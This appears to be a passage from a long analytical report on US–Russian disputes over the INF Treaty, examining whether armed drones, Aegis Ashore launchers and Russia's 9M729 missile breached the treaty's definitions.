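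Work on the armed Predator moved quickly after the clearance. By July 2001 the White House wanted Predators "capable of being armed" in Afghanistan by 1 September, and the Air Force asked the Army for ten Hellfires and three launchers within eight days. After the attacks of 11 September, an Air Force unit flew armed Predators over Afghanistan for the CIA from a trailer on the agency's campus in Virginia. One of them, number 3034, carried out the first lethal strike by such a drone.

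### When Russia complained

The State Department said in December 2017 that Russia had first raised armed drones "over 15 years ago" in the Special Verification Commission. That puts the complaint before the end of 2002, but the records of the commission's meetings differ on how much earlier it must have been.

The Congressional Research Service records that the commission did not meet between 2000 and 2016. If so, Russia must have raised drones by December 2000, at the Geneva session on the end of inspections or earlier. That session took place about a week before Gansler's clearance, so Russian delegates would have been objecting to a weapon that American lawyers were still examining. They could have read about the suspended tests in Flight International a month before. *A Russian View* (2019), however, says that the commission's activities ended in 2003. In that case, Russia might have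 waited until the United States had used armed Predators in war.

### The Russian reading

Russia's case rests on the wording of Article II. An armed Predator is unmanned and self-propelled, and it stays up by the lift of its wings, as the definition of a cruise missile requires. It also takes off from land, delivers weapons and, by the estimate above, has a range within the treaty's limits. The table compares it with the BGM-109G, the American cruise missile that the treaty eliminated by name.

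| Feature | BGM-109G cruise missile | Armed Predator |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | None on board; follows a programmed route | None on board; a crew steers it by radio |
| Propulsion and lift | Own engine and wings | Own engine and wings |
| Start of flight | Leaves a truck-mounted launcher | Takes off from a runway |
| Weapon | A warhead inside the missile | Hellfire missiles under the wings |
| End of flight | Destroyed at the target | Lands and can fly again |

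The definition doesn't separate the two columns. It doesn't require a launcher or a warhead inside the vehicle, and it doesn't specify how the flight ends. Its use of "vehicle" instead of "missile" also supports Russia's case. A reader may infer that the negotiators chose the broader noun for winged craft because their designs vary more.

The treaty also uses the word "means" to define a cruise missile as such a vehicle. A legal definition worded this way ordinarily replaces the term's everyday meaning. Russia can therefore argue that it doesn't matter whether people would normally call a Predator a missile.

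Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, gave this reading after the treaty had ended. He said the treaty's definition of a ground-based cruise missile "completely covered" drones that performed attack functions (Lokmat Times, *US refused to accept our proposal to include protocol on drones*, 2019). The State Department's lawyers had reached much the same conclusion about the Predator in 2000, so the Russian position had some legal support.

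### The American reading

The State Department answered in a December 2017 fact sheet, reproduced by DefenseMirror, that the treaty places no restriction on "two-way, reusable, armed UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles). "In the U.S. view", it added, the treaty's word "missile" meant a one-way system. It named five drones that the United States used in armed versions, the Hunter, Shadow, Predator, Gray Eagle and Reaper, and said that all five were two-way and reusable. Brian McKeon, the Pentagon official who defended the target missiles before Congress in December 2014, had used nearly the same words about drones.

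The phrase "in the U.S. view" is accurate, because Article II does not contain "one-way", "two-way" or "reusable", and the department cited no statement from the negotiations in which the Soviet side accepted the distinction. The department's own 1988 analysis for the Senate doesn't contain the distinction either. It lists ground launch, weapon delivery and range as the three factors that determine whether a cruise missile comes under the treaty. This list doesn't rule out the later American reading, because it applies only to things that are already cruise missiles. Still, if the department had thought in 1988 that the word "missile" needed a limit, it would probably have mentioned one.

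The usual rule of interpretation, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is to read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of its purpose. Several parts of the context support the US position.

One provision is the INF Treaty's rule for measuring a cruise missile's range, which takes the distance "from the point of launch to the point of impact". A Predator on a normal mission has no point of impact because it lands, possibly on the runway it took off from. The rule also assumes that the vehicle flies "in its standard design mode", and a Predator is designed to return with some fuel left.

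Russia can fairly reply that the same rule has the missile "flying until fuel exhaustion", which is hypothetical for most cruise missiles too, since they usually hit their targets before they run out of fuel. A Predator that flew until its fuel ran out would also come down somewhere, so the rule can give a range for a drone, as the estimate above did. The rule does show that its drafters were picturing vehicles that do not come back, which is useful evidence of what they meant by a missile. But they wrote it to measure range, and it does not exempt vehicles that can land.

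The treaty's provisions on launchers support the American reading more strongly. Article II defines a launcher of ground-launched cruise missiles as a fixed launcher or a mobile land-based "transporter-erector-launcher mechanism", and much of the treaty concerns such equipment. A Predator has no such launcher because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a drone is self-contained and takes off and lands like an aircraft. If armed drones were cruise missiles, a party could have a force of banned weapons without any banned launchers, and the launcher provisions would not restrain it.

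This argument doesn't cover every drone. The Shadow, one of the five on the State Department's list, takes off from a rail catapult, which is a launcher in the ordinary sense of the word. For such drones, the United States would have to rely on the fact that they return.

The negotiating history also helps the American case a little. The Congressional Research Service records that early Soviet proposals would have limited some nuclear-capable American aircraft in Europe, but the final treaty left aircraft out. A crewed fighter could legally take off from a German airfield, drop bombs 800 kilometres away and return. The parties probably did not mean to ban an aircraft that did the same job, more slowly and with smaller weapons, just because its pilot sat on the ground.

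But the treaty's definition of a cruise missile includes the word "unmanned" to exclude crewed aircraft, which also have engines and fly on wings. Russia can argue that the negotiators drew the boundary at whether a vehicle had a crew, and that the United States wanted to move it to whether the vehicle came back. Either test would have classified the weapons in service in 1987 the same way, and the armed Predator was the first important weapon for which the choice of test mattered.

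### Two weaker American arguments

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, suggested that drones are not necessarily "unmanned", since pilots fly them from the ground. This is hard to accept, because "unmanned" ordinarily means that nobody is in the vehicle, and the State Department itself called these aircraft "unmanned aerial vehicles" in the fact sheet that defended them.

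The argument would also have created a large loophole in the treaty. Engineers can give a cruise missile a radio link that lets an operator on the ground steer it or choose its target in flight. If remote control made a vehicle manned, either country could have escaped the ban by giving its missiles a radio link and an operator. The United States would surely have objected if Russia had defended a new missile that way.

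The research service also argued that drones are "platforms that carry weapons, not weapons themselves". That describes a Predator accurately, but the treaty's term is "weapon-delivery vehicle", which doesn't require the vehicle itself to be a weapon. The notes of 1988 cover missiles that "carry" weapons as well as those "used as" weapons. One version of the Tomahawk, for example, scattered small bombs over its targets. Nobody would have argued that a ground-launched version of it was legal because the missile only carried the bombs.

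The platform argument is of some use in deciding whether a Predator is a missile. People ordinarily call a vehicle that releases a missile and returns to base an aircraft, and they call the thing it releases the missile, which helps to show that a Predator isn't one. But once a reader has decided that a Predator is a missile, calling it a platform cannot take it out of the treaty.

The American conclusion seems better, mainly because the parties did not restrict aircraft and based the treaty's controls on launchers. However, the definition's wording favours Russia, and the American reading depends on a condition that the text doesn't state. The treaty provided for no court to settle the dispute, and a neutral one might have ruled for either side.

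### Russia's own armed drones

The State Department ended its defence of the drones by countering that Russian firms had "pursued the development of armed UAVs for years" and that it understood the Russian government to have supported such work. The fact sheet names no firm, aircraft or test.

Even if the charge is correct, it doesn't by itself show that Russia broke the treaty as Russia read it. Designing a drone was legal. To break the treaty, Russia would have had to produce or flight-test a drone that could fly at least 500 kilometres on its fuel, and test or deploy that type with weapons. An armed drone that couldn't fly that far would have been legal under either government's reading.

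The charge is more relevant to what Russia believed. The conduct of the parties to a treaty counts in interpreting it when that conduct shows they agree on its meaning. American Predator strikes could not show agreement, because Russia had objected to them. Russian work on long-range armed drones would have been better evidence, since a government that sincerely thought such aircraft illegal would not be expected to sponsor them. Russia could still have said that it was preparing for the treaty's end or responding to an American breach.

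### The protocol that Russia says it offered

On 25 October 2019, some twelve weeks after the treaty ended, Ryabkov told a press conference that Russia had offered to settle the matter by adding to the treaty. According to TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty*, he recalled the Americans telling the Russians to "stop playing the fool", because a cruise missile had "a one-way ticket" and a combat drone returned to base. He said the Russians replied that they understood the difference, and proposed a provision or protocol stating that the definition did not include combat drones because they were recoverable. He said the United States did not want it.

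Ryabkov gave no date for the offer and quoted no draft. He was speaking while each government was blaming the other for the treaty's collapse, and he used the episode as an example of American unwillingness to negotiate. The State Department summarized the drone dispute in a December 2017 fact sheet without mentioning such a proposal, but that is weak evidence against him, because the fact sheet was short and Russia may have made the offer later. The American reply he describes matches what US officials were saying in public, which makes that part of his account plausible.

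If the account is accurate, Russia did not want the United States to give up its drones. It agreed that they differed from cruise missiles, and on how, and objected only that the treaty's text did not make this distinction. The complaint therefore looks more like an insistence on the letter of the treaty, or a claim kept in reserve for bargaining, than alarm about a military threat.

A protocol would have settled for both countries whether a drone that returns is a cruise missile. Russia could then have built long-range armed drones without contradicting its own complaint. The protocol would presumably also have confirmed the other half of the American reading, that an unmanned aircraft built to crash into its target was a missile, so ground-launched one-way attack drones that could fly 500 kilometres or more would have remained banned.

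Operators can deliberately crash almost any drone into a target, so a rule that exempted only aircraft incapable of a one-way attack would have exempted almost none. A workable rule would have had to depend on how the owner had designed and tested the type. Satellites can observe landing gear and repeated landings, so this would have been easier to check than the purpose of a Hera launch. Harder cases would have included a drone that attacks by crashing but can land and be reused if it finds no target. The parties would have had to decide whether such a drone counted as "recoverable".

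According to the White House message of 1988, amendments to the treaty had to be ratified in the same way as the treaty itself, which in the United States required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Special Verification Commission could agree on changes without ratification only if they were technical adjustments to the procedures for inspecting and destroying missiles. A rule on which weapons the treaty covered would not have qualified.

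The two governments had once used a less formal method, an exchange of notes about weapon-delivery vehicles. The American note, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that it and a matching Soviet reply "shall constitute an agreement". A similar exchange could have recorded that both sides had always understood "missile" to exclude aircraft that return. The precedent is imperfect, though, because the governments exchanged those notes before the Senate approved the treaty, so the Senate was able to write the understanding into its approval. If the governments had exchanged notes thirty years later, senators might have objected that the president was amending a treaty without them.

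Ryabkov did not say what reason the Americans gave for refusing. They may have feared that a new exclusion would imply that the old text had covered armed drones, and so that the United States had been in breach since its first Hellfire tests. The protocol could have addressed that worry by stating that it only confirmed the existing meaning. The Americans may also have been reluctant to reopen the treaty, or to let Russia present a concession on drones as part of an exchange when their main complaint was about a Russian missile. Ryabkov claimed only that the protocol would have removed one of Russia's concerns. Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania and Poland would have remained.

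## Aegis Ashore launchers in Romania and Poland, 2009 to 2018

According to Kubiak (2018), in *The INF Treaty*, the most serious of Russia's three complaints was about the launchers at the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. Russia could point to flights by the target rockets and armed drones, but its complaint about the launchers was that the United States might load them with Tomahawk cruise missiles instead of defensive interceptors. The Tomahawk, a US Navy weapon, can fly well over 1,000 kilometres.

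### How one launcher holds different missiles

Aegis is the system that links the radar, computers and missiles of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. The missiles stand upright below deck in the Mk-41 vertical launching system, which is built from modules of eight cells. A destroyer has 32 cells near the bow and 64 near the stern, and a cruiser has up to 128. Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of American missile defences, describes the launcher in detail in *Russia may have violated the INF Treaty*, an article reprinted by Peace Magazine (Postol, 2019).

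Each missile arrives in a canister, which protects it in storage and serves as its launch tube. According to Postol, the canisters for a Tomahawk and an SM-3 interceptor are both 264 inches (6.7 metres) long, look the same from outside, and connect to the launcher through the same 145-pin plug. Electronics in the canister send the missile's type, position and condition to a computer called the launch control unit.

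At launch, the missile's rocket motor ignites inside the canister, the module vents the exhaust, and the missile flies straight up. An SM-3 climbs into space and destroys a warhead by colliding with it. A Tomahawk drops its booster, unfolds its wings and flies at low altitude, powered by a small jet engine.

The SM-3 and the Tomahawk share a launcher but need different fire control, the equipment that aims and commands a weapon. An SM-3 needs a radar to track the incoming missile and computers to calculate where to intercept it. A Tomahawk needs a target and a planned route, which operators on a ship load into it from a separate set of computers and consoles.

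The common launcher is very useful to the Navy because it can change a ship's mix of weapons by changing the canisters. Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, told the American broadcaster VOA that the Navy "basically designs its weapons to fit the launcher".

### The two sites

Barack Obama and his defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced a new plan for missile defence in Europe on 17 September 2009. It replaced the Bush administration's plan for larger interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Under the new plan, the United States would put the Aegis radar, computers and launchers on land, an arrangement called Aegis Ashore.

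The site at Deveselu in Romania became operational on 12 May 2016, and construction officially began the next day at Redzikowo in Poland, according to MEMRI's *Official Russian Campaign Against NATO's Ballistic Missile Defense System In Europe* (2016). The Romanian site has three modules, with 24 cells in all, a short distance from the radar building. The United States planned to open a similar site in Poland in 2018 but missed that date, so until the end of that year Russia was complaining about one working site and one still under construction. In February 2020 the head of the US Missile Defense Agency promised to activate the Polish site in 2021, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Aegis Ashore*.

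At the Romanian site's activation, Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, said the site was there because of Iran's missiles and there were "no plans at all" to use it against Russian ones, VOA reported.

Twenty-four Tomahawks would have added little to American firepower. One destroyer has four times as many cells, and the treaty let the United States sail Tomahawks into the Baltic or the Black Sea. The Deveselu cells also cannot move, so Russia would know where to aim. But the treaty made no exception for small numbers of banned launchers, so these points affect how much reason Russia had for alarm, not whether the launchers were legal.

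### How Russia put the complaint

Russian officials became more certain as the Romanian site progressed. In the summer of 2014, the Foreign Ministry said that a land-based Mk-41 "can be perceived as" a direct violation, in a statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk. In October 2015, Mikhail Ulyanov, head of the ministry's arms control department, called the planned deployment "a massive breach". By April 2017, with the site in operation, the ministry called it "undeniably a grave violation", according to Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017).

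Russian officials varied in how they described the launcher. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov spoke of "universal Mk-41 launchers" in remarks reproduced by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. In April 2017, the foreign ministry described the Romanian launcher only as "similar to" the Mk-41. Stephen Flanagan of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, summed up the Russian position for VOA as "practically identical". All these versions include the claim that the launcher could fire a Tomahawk.

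Russia had objected to American missile defences in Europe before the plans included any Mk-41s. According to the Congressional Research Service, Vladimir Putin threatened in 2007 to leave the INF Treaty over the Bush plan. The April 2017 statement listed missile defence first among eleven American actions that Russia found unacceptable. It is therefore quite possible that Russia would have opposed the system anyway and that the Tomahawk argument was a convenient legal objection, though that would not make the argument wrong.

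### The exemption for interceptors

Paragraph 3 of Article VII exempts a ground-launched ballistic missile if its owner developed and tested the type "solely to intercept and counter objects not located on the surface of the earth". The State Department relied on this paragraph for the SM-3 in its December 2017 fact sheet, and Russia did not dispute the missile's exemption in the statements quoted above. The Navy's use of an SM-3 to destroy a failing American satellite in 2008 was consistent with the exemption, because a satellite is not on the Earth's surface.

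The word "solely" makes the exemption easy to lose. The exemption applies to a whole type of missile, so if the United States had tested one SM-3 against a ship or a building, every SM-3 would have lost it.

The paragraph exempts missiles and does not mention launchers. A launcher that holds only SM-3s holds nothing illegal, but the paragraph would not exempt it if it also counted as a cruise missile launcher. Thomas Moore, the former Senate staff member who answered Russia's 2014 complaints in Arms Control Wonk, did not separate the missile exemption from the status of the launcher. He argued that a land-based launcher whose "exclusive purpose" was to fire interceptors did not appear to be a violation on its face, but Russia's complaint was that this purpose might not be exclusive.

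### When a launcher becomes illegal

Paragraph 4 of Article II defines a GLCM launcher as a fixed launcher, or a mobile land-based one, "for launching a GLCM". Article VII extends this to whole types of launcher (Reagan Library, 1987). Under paragraph 7, if a party has tested one launcher for launching a GLCM, all launchers of that type count as tested for it. Under paragraph 8, if one launcher has "contained or launched" a particular type of GLCM, all launchers of its type count as launchers of that missile. Article VI bans the production of launchers for missiles in the prohibited range.

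The Congressional Research Service calls the treaty's definitions of a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) and a GLCM launcher "somewhat circular". A Tomahawk in a ship's launch cell is a legal sea-launched missile. If the Navy moves it to a similar cell on land, it becomes a GLCM only if the cell is a GLCM launcher, and the cell is a GLCM launcher only if the missile is a GLCM. The treaty does not define "ground-launched", so there is no obvious way to decide which to classify first.

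The negotiators knew that one basic missile design could serve on land and at sea, because the banned BGM-109G was a land-based version of the Tomahawk. But the BGM-109G had its own truck-mounted launcher, which nobody would have confused with a ship's launcher. The Navy's first ship with a Mk-41 had entered service only in 1986, and the negotiators had no reason then to expect such launchers in Romania.

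Paragraph 11 of Article VII helps resolve this circularity. Under it, a cruise missile not meant for use from the ground does not become a GLCM when test-launched from land, provided that the launcher is fixed, stands at a test site, is used only for tests and is "distinguishable from GLCM launchers". This exception would be unnecessary unless a launch from land could otherwise turn a naval missile into a GLCM. So if the United States had fired a Tomahawk from Deveselu, the missile would have become a GLCM and the cell a GLCM launcher at the same moment.

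The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* (2019) concludes from paragraph 7 that a launcher breaks the treaty only if it launches a prohibited missile from the ground. This is slightly too generous to the United States, because paragraph 8 also covers a launcher that has "contained" one. A single Tomahawk in a launcher cell in Romania, ready for use in war, would probably have broken the treaty.

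In the remaining case, the one the two governments disputed, a land-based launcher has never held a Tomahawk. Whether the definition covers it depends on the meaning of the word "for".

| Meaning given to "for launching a GLCM" | When a land-based launcher becomes illegal | Romanian site with only SM-3s |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | When it could fire a cruise missile of banned range | Illegal, if Russia is right about the equipment |
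| Purpose | When its owner designs or equips it to fire one | Legal, unless the United States equipped it for Tomahawks |
| Past use | When it, or another launcher of its type, has held or fired one | Legal |

Russia's complaint depends on the capability reading, which fits the treaty's text badly. In ordinary English, a launcher "for" a missile is one intended for it. If capability were enough, the drafters would hardly have needed rules that define a launcher's type by what it has contained, launched or been tested with. The capability reading would also have raised doubts about other equipment. Moore pointed to the Club-K, a Russian cruise missile launcher hidden in a freight container and advertised for use from trucks and trains, though he conceded that its missiles' range was hard to establish.

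The State Department relied mainly on past use. It said in the fact sheet reproduced by DefenseMirror that Aegis Ashore had "never contained, launched, or been tested for launching" a prohibited missile and "as a result" was not a prohibited launcher. Taken alone, this reasoning would allow a government to build hundreds of land-based launchers designed for Tomahawks, leave them empty, and call them legal until it loaded them.

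The purpose reading avoids both problems and is probably the best of the three. It required the United States to show that it had not built the site to fire cruise missiles. The launcher's history alone could not show this, so the technical details matter.

### Whether the ship and shore launchers are one type

The Navy has fired many Tomahawks from Mk-41 launchers at sea. Under the type rules, those launches do not support Russia's complaint about the Romanian launchers, even if the two are identical, because paragraphs 7 and 8 refer only to ground-launched missiles. The Federation of American Scientists takes this position, calling them the same type of launcher but finding no violation.

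Treating the ship and shore launchers as one type would also mean that, if the United States had fired one Tomahawk from land, paragraph 8 would on its face have turned every Mk-41 in the fleet into a GLCM launcher. Neither government can have intended that, because the treaty did not restrict ships. The definition in Article II would probably have prevented it, since it covers only fixed launchers and mobile land-based ones, and a launcher aboard a ship is hardly either.

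The type rule could more realistically have been applied from one land site to another. The United States has an Aegis Ashore test complex in Hawaii, from which it launched an SM-3 in early 2014, according to Moore. If it had fired a Tomahawk from the launcher there, Russia could have argued that the launch counted against the Romanian site too. The United States would then have had to show that the Hawaiian launcher met the conditions of paragraph 11, including being distinguishable from launchers meant for war.

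The State Department nevertheless insisted that Aegis Ashore used "some of the same structural components" as the shipboard system but was "not the same launcher". Neither Article II nor Article VII specifies how much two launchers must differ to be separate types, or whether differences in software count.

One hint is paragraph 2 of Article VI, which allowed a party to build a missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. This covered the Soviet SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage resembled that of the SS-20. For missile stages, then, the drafters' test was whether one could replace another. The American position looks weak by that test, because a canister that fits a ship's Mk-41 apparently fits the shore launcher too. But the provision concerns missile stages, and reading it as a general definition of "type" is a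 stretch.

It is more useful as an example of how the negotiators handled a resemblance they foresaw. They wrote a specific exception for the stage, and Moore says this exception made continuous monitoring at the Soviet missile plant necessary. They made no such arrangement for interceptor launchers.

The United States also cited the launcher rules in accusing Russia. *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* (Reif, 2015) reports that in June 2015 the State Department added two paragraphs about these rules to its annual report on Russian compliance. Pavel Podvig, a researcher affiliated with Stanford University, took this as support for his theory that Russia had tested a naval cruise missile from a mobile ground launcher. That would have been a breach, because paragraph 11 allows such tests only from a fixed launcher. The Congressional Research Service doubted the theory because American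 officials kept describing the missile as ground-launched. Either way, the United States was accusing Russia over launches it believed had happened, which is consistent with its defence of the Aegis Ashore launchers, which had never fired a cruise missile.

### The American evidence about the sites

The State Department said in its fact sheet that Aegis Ashore "lacks the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" to launch a Tomahawk. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Tomahawk and the Future of Stability and Deterrence in Europe* (2025) accepts that the cells could physically hold Tomahawks, because the SM-3 interceptor and the Tomahawk use the same "strike" version of the Mk-41, but repeats that the site cannot plan and launch a strike with them. On a ship, separate Tomahawk computers and consoles do this. If the United States left those out at Deveselu,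 their absence is good evidence of the site's purpose.

The State Department also cited the agreements with the host countries. In *A Decade of U.S.-Romanian Missile Defense Cooperation*, Dodge (2021) writes that the agreement with Romania allows only defensive use of the site and forbids test launches, and thinks new capabilities would most likely have required the two governments to renegotiate it. The two allies could change these terms without asking Russia, but the terms still make a secret conversion harder, because Romanian officials would have to agree to it or fail to notice it. NATO also formally operated the site, so more governments might have found out.

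Russia could check very little of this from outside the sites. A satellite can count the cells and may photograph a crane lifting a canister, but it can't show which missile is in the canister or which programs are on the computers. The Federation of American Scientists observed that unless the United States took some step to open the sites to view, Russia had to "rely solely on an American promise". The State Department had said that the sites lacked certain equipment, but it did not say how long installing that equipment would take.

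Russian officials made little use of these weaknesses in the statements quoted here. They repeated that the launchers could fire Tomahawks and did not answer the argument about software. In February 2019, Postol argued more fully that the American distinctions could not be seen from outside and were easy to reverse.

### Postol's case and its critics

Postol maintains that the mechanical and electronic components at the two sites are "unmodified" from those on warships. He writes that the United States has only rearranged them on land, putting the launcher modules a short distance from the radar building instead of under a deck. Because the launcher was designed from the start for several kinds of missile, the canister's plug, dimensions and electronics already suit a Tomahawk.

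To explain the software, he compares a canister to a USB flash drive and the launch control unit to a laptop. A laptop that doesn't recognise a new device needs a driver, a small program its owner can install in minutes. He thinks the Aegis computers need something similar to recognise a Tomahawk, and that the launch control unit can take new instructions from disks and other standard equipment. He concludes that there is no reason the sites "could not quickly be readied to launch cruise missiles". He adds that the same components could control more than 100 missiles if the United States installed more cells.

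Postol's mechanical argument is his strongest, and even critics of the Russian position agree with much of it. Moore conceded in 2014 that what a Mk-41 fires at sea depends on the canister and that "certain software changes" can modify it. The Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk-41 in August 2019, just after the treaty ended, though it told Jane's that this was not the Aegis Ashore system.

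The flash drive comparison is less convincing. A driver would let the launcher recognise a Tomahawk and perhaps ignite its booster, but somebody would still have to plan the route and load it into the missile. Postol's article does not separately discuss the shipboard equipment for this. He treats the State Department's whole list of missing items as a software problem, although the list also includes fire control hardware and support equipment. The United States could presumably bring in consoles and trained crews, but that would take more work than installing a driver, and more people would know about it.

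His claim that the components are unmodified contradicts the State Department, and the published evidence does not settle which is right. He relies on diagrams and on a briefing by a former Lockheed Martin engineer who worked on the Mk-41. These are good evidence of the naval launcher's design, but weaker evidence of what the United States installed in Romania.

Postol also argues that the Aegis radar is too weak, and the interceptors too slow, to stop long-range Iranian missiles. He and his colleague George Lewis published this criticism soon after Obama's announcement, and he says that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later confirmed it. He suggests that if the sites are useless for their stated purpose, Russia may reasonably wonder whether they have another. These flaws may explain Russian suspicion, but they are poor evidence of a plan to attack, since governments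 often buy defences that work badly. Postol himself thinks that bad technical advice may have led the Obama administration into an "epic blunder".

He also warns of a "near-zero warning" nuclear strike. The United States had retired its nuclear Tomahawks between 2010 and 2013, so it would first have had to make new ones. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, and Moscow is roughly 1,600 kilometres from Deveselu and 1,300 from Redzikowo, so the flight would take one and a half to two hours. The warning could still be very short if Russian radars failed to detect the low-flying missile, but the same is true of a Tomahawk launched from a ship, which the treaty allowed.

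Postol's legal claim is more limited than Russia's. He writes that the sites would violate the treaty "if equipped with cruise missiles", and that Russia was right to raise the possibility of a "preparatory violation", a category the treaty does not contain. Even if his technical case is entirely correct, it shows that the United States could have broken the treaty quickly. That ability would itself be a breach only under the capability reading.

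### What a visible difference could have shown

Earlier arms control agreements had a way to distinguish equipment that looks alike but does different jobs. The parties required "functionally related observable differences", which are visible physical features that show an item cannot do the task the agreement limits. The 1979 SALT II agreement limited heavy bombers and used these differences to distinguish them from other aircraft of the same basic design. For example, observers can see that an aircraft without a bomb bay isn't ready to drop bombs, and its owner would need time to add one.

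A difference can also be observable without being functional. In the 1980s the US Air Force added a curved fairing where the wing met the body on B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The fairing played no part in launching missiles. It was a label, and labels of this kind are reliable only if their owners apply them honestly.

The INF Treaty required neither kind of difference for interceptor launchers. It banned whole classes of missile and their launchers, so in 1987 there was no large group of legal land-based launchers to tell apart from illegal ones. The drafters saw the need in one case. They required test launchers for naval missiles to be "distinguishable", but did not say how. If they had put the same word in the exemption for interceptors, the United States would have had to design Aegis Ashore with a visible difference from the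 start.

In *Preserving the INF Treaty* (2017), Kristensen, Meier and colleagues proposed that the United States voluntarily add an observable difference between the land-based launchers and those on ships. They said the difference should "ideally" be functional, but did not describe it.

It would have been hard to design a shore launcher that visibly could not fire Tomahawks. Smaller cells would not have worked, because an SM-3 is about 6.5 metres long, a Tomahawk with its booster is about 6.25, and they are almost equally thick, so any cell that fits the interceptor also fits the cruise missile. Engineers could instead have given the shore launchers a different plug, or metal guides that accept only a specially shaped canister. The United States would then have needed separate canisters for its land sites and lost part of the benefit of using a naval system. Russia would also have needed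 an inspection to confirm the change, because a satellite couldn't see a plug or a guide inside a cell. A differently shaped hatch or an unusual arrangement of cells would be visible from space, but would show only that this was a shore launcher, which was already clear from its location in Romania.

Kristensen and colleagues offered an alternative that required no new hardware. Russian inspectors would visit the sites periodically and pick one or two launch tubes at random, and the Americans would open them to show that the tubes held interceptors. Because the canisters look alike from outside, the inspectors would have had to see inside them too.

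If inspectors opened two of the 24 cells and six held Tomahawks, they would have roughly a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. Over four such visits, the chance would rise to about 91 per cent. If only one cell held a Tomahawk, inspectors would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding it in a single visit. Repeated inspections would therefore be likely to detect a force large enough to matter but could easily miss a token violation. This assumes that the United States could not swap canisters just before the inspectors arrived. An inspection also shows only what is in the cells that day, so it could not rule out a later conversion, although regular visits would make one riskier.

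The treaty gave Russia no right to such visits, since its inspections had ended in 2001. Thielmann, Meier and Zagorski (2019), in *Rising from the Ashes*, called this a gap and recommended that any future treaty provide for exhibitions of disputed weapons. To exhibit the Aegis Ashore launchers, the United States would have needed the consent of Romania and Poland, and presumably a NATO decision. The Congressional Research Service thought some such gesture might be worthwhile for political reasons even though the treaty did not require it, and the United States and Russia both returned to the idea of inspections after the treaty had ended. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that Putin objected chiefly to having any missile defences in Europe, in which case inspections of the launch tubes would not have satisfied him.

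## How the accusations became mutual and the treaty ended, 2013 to 2019

In May 2013 Rose Gottemoeller, who handled arms control at the State Department, told Russian officials that the United States was concerned about a new Russian cruise missile. For more than a decade, Russia had made most of the published complaints about compliance with the INF Treaty. Now the two governments accused each other, and each expected the other to give way first.

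### The American charge

Russia began testing the missile as early as 2008, and by the end of 2011 the Obama administration considered it a compliance concern, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says*, which drew on New York Times reporting. In early July 2014 a committee of the president's most senior security officials agreed unanimously that Russia had committed a "serious violation". Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin about it on 28 July, and the State Department published the charge in its annual arms control compliance report.

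The department did not name the missile or say when or how often Russia had tested it. Some outsiders suspected the 9M728, a short-range cruise missile for Russia's Iskander launchers, but a diplomat familiar with the dispute said the Americans meant a different missile. Pifer and Meier (2018), in *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*, attribute the secrecy to a wish to avoid revealing how the United States had learned of the missile. The secrecy also made the charge easy for Russia to dismiss.

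American officials gave Russia more detail in private. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), they provided the coordinates of the tests, the Russian name for the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies that built the missile. The department says Russia still denied the missile's existence for more than four years.

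On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly identified the disputed missile as the 9M729, RFE/RL (2017) reported. Ten days later Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the Americans had supplied the name of a "missile research project" and that the missile complied with the treaty, according to *Trump Sets INF Response Strategy* (Reif, 2018). American officials believed that Russia had gone well beyond research, and a senior US general had told Congress in March that Russia had deployed the missile.

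### Two flights that looked legal

Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the alleged method at a press briefing in late November 2018. His office published his opening statement in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*.

Coats said that Russia first flew the 9M729 "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. Paragraph 11 of Article VII allowed such flights from a test launcher, but only if the cruise missile was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode", such as one meant for ships.

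Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, Coats said, but kept those flights below 500 kilometres, the treaty's lower limit.

Each flight had an innocent explanation, but the two explanations can't both be true if the same missile was used. The short flights would show that Russia meant to use the missile from the ground, so paragraph 11 would not excuse the long ones. Since the long flights would show that it could fly more than 500 kilometres, the mobile version would be illegal however short its own flights were. No single flight would have shown the breach. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this indirect way of testing partly explains why the Obama administration had released no "smoking gun".

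The charge therefore depends on whether both launchers fired the same type of missile, and the disputes over Hera and the Mk-41 had shown that the treaty does not define "type". Russia was also developing other cruise missiles and testing them at the same site, and Coats thought it had expected those tests to conceal the disputed ones. A radar can measure how far each missile flew, but establishing from a distance that two similar missiles were one design would be much harder. The United States has not published the intelligence behind its conclusion that they were.

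Paragraph 11 had the same weakness as the exemption for booster systems. Russia's critics could check whether a launcher was fixed and at a test site, but not whether a missile was "to be used" on land, which depended on its owner's plans. So the main American charge was also about an exemption, which Russia had allegedly used to hide that it was developing a banned weapon.

American descriptions of the tests were not always consistent. In April 2014 Congressman Brad Sherman said that Russia claimed to have tested a naval missile but had used what looked like an operational ground launcher. That would have broken paragraph 11 without any second series of flights. In 2015 Gottemoeller spoke of a missile tested "as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to banned ranges, which fits Coats's account only if the flights from the fixed launcher count as tests of such a system. Officials may have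 differed because they were saying as little as possible about secret intelligence, but the inconsistencies gave outside experts reason to hesitate.

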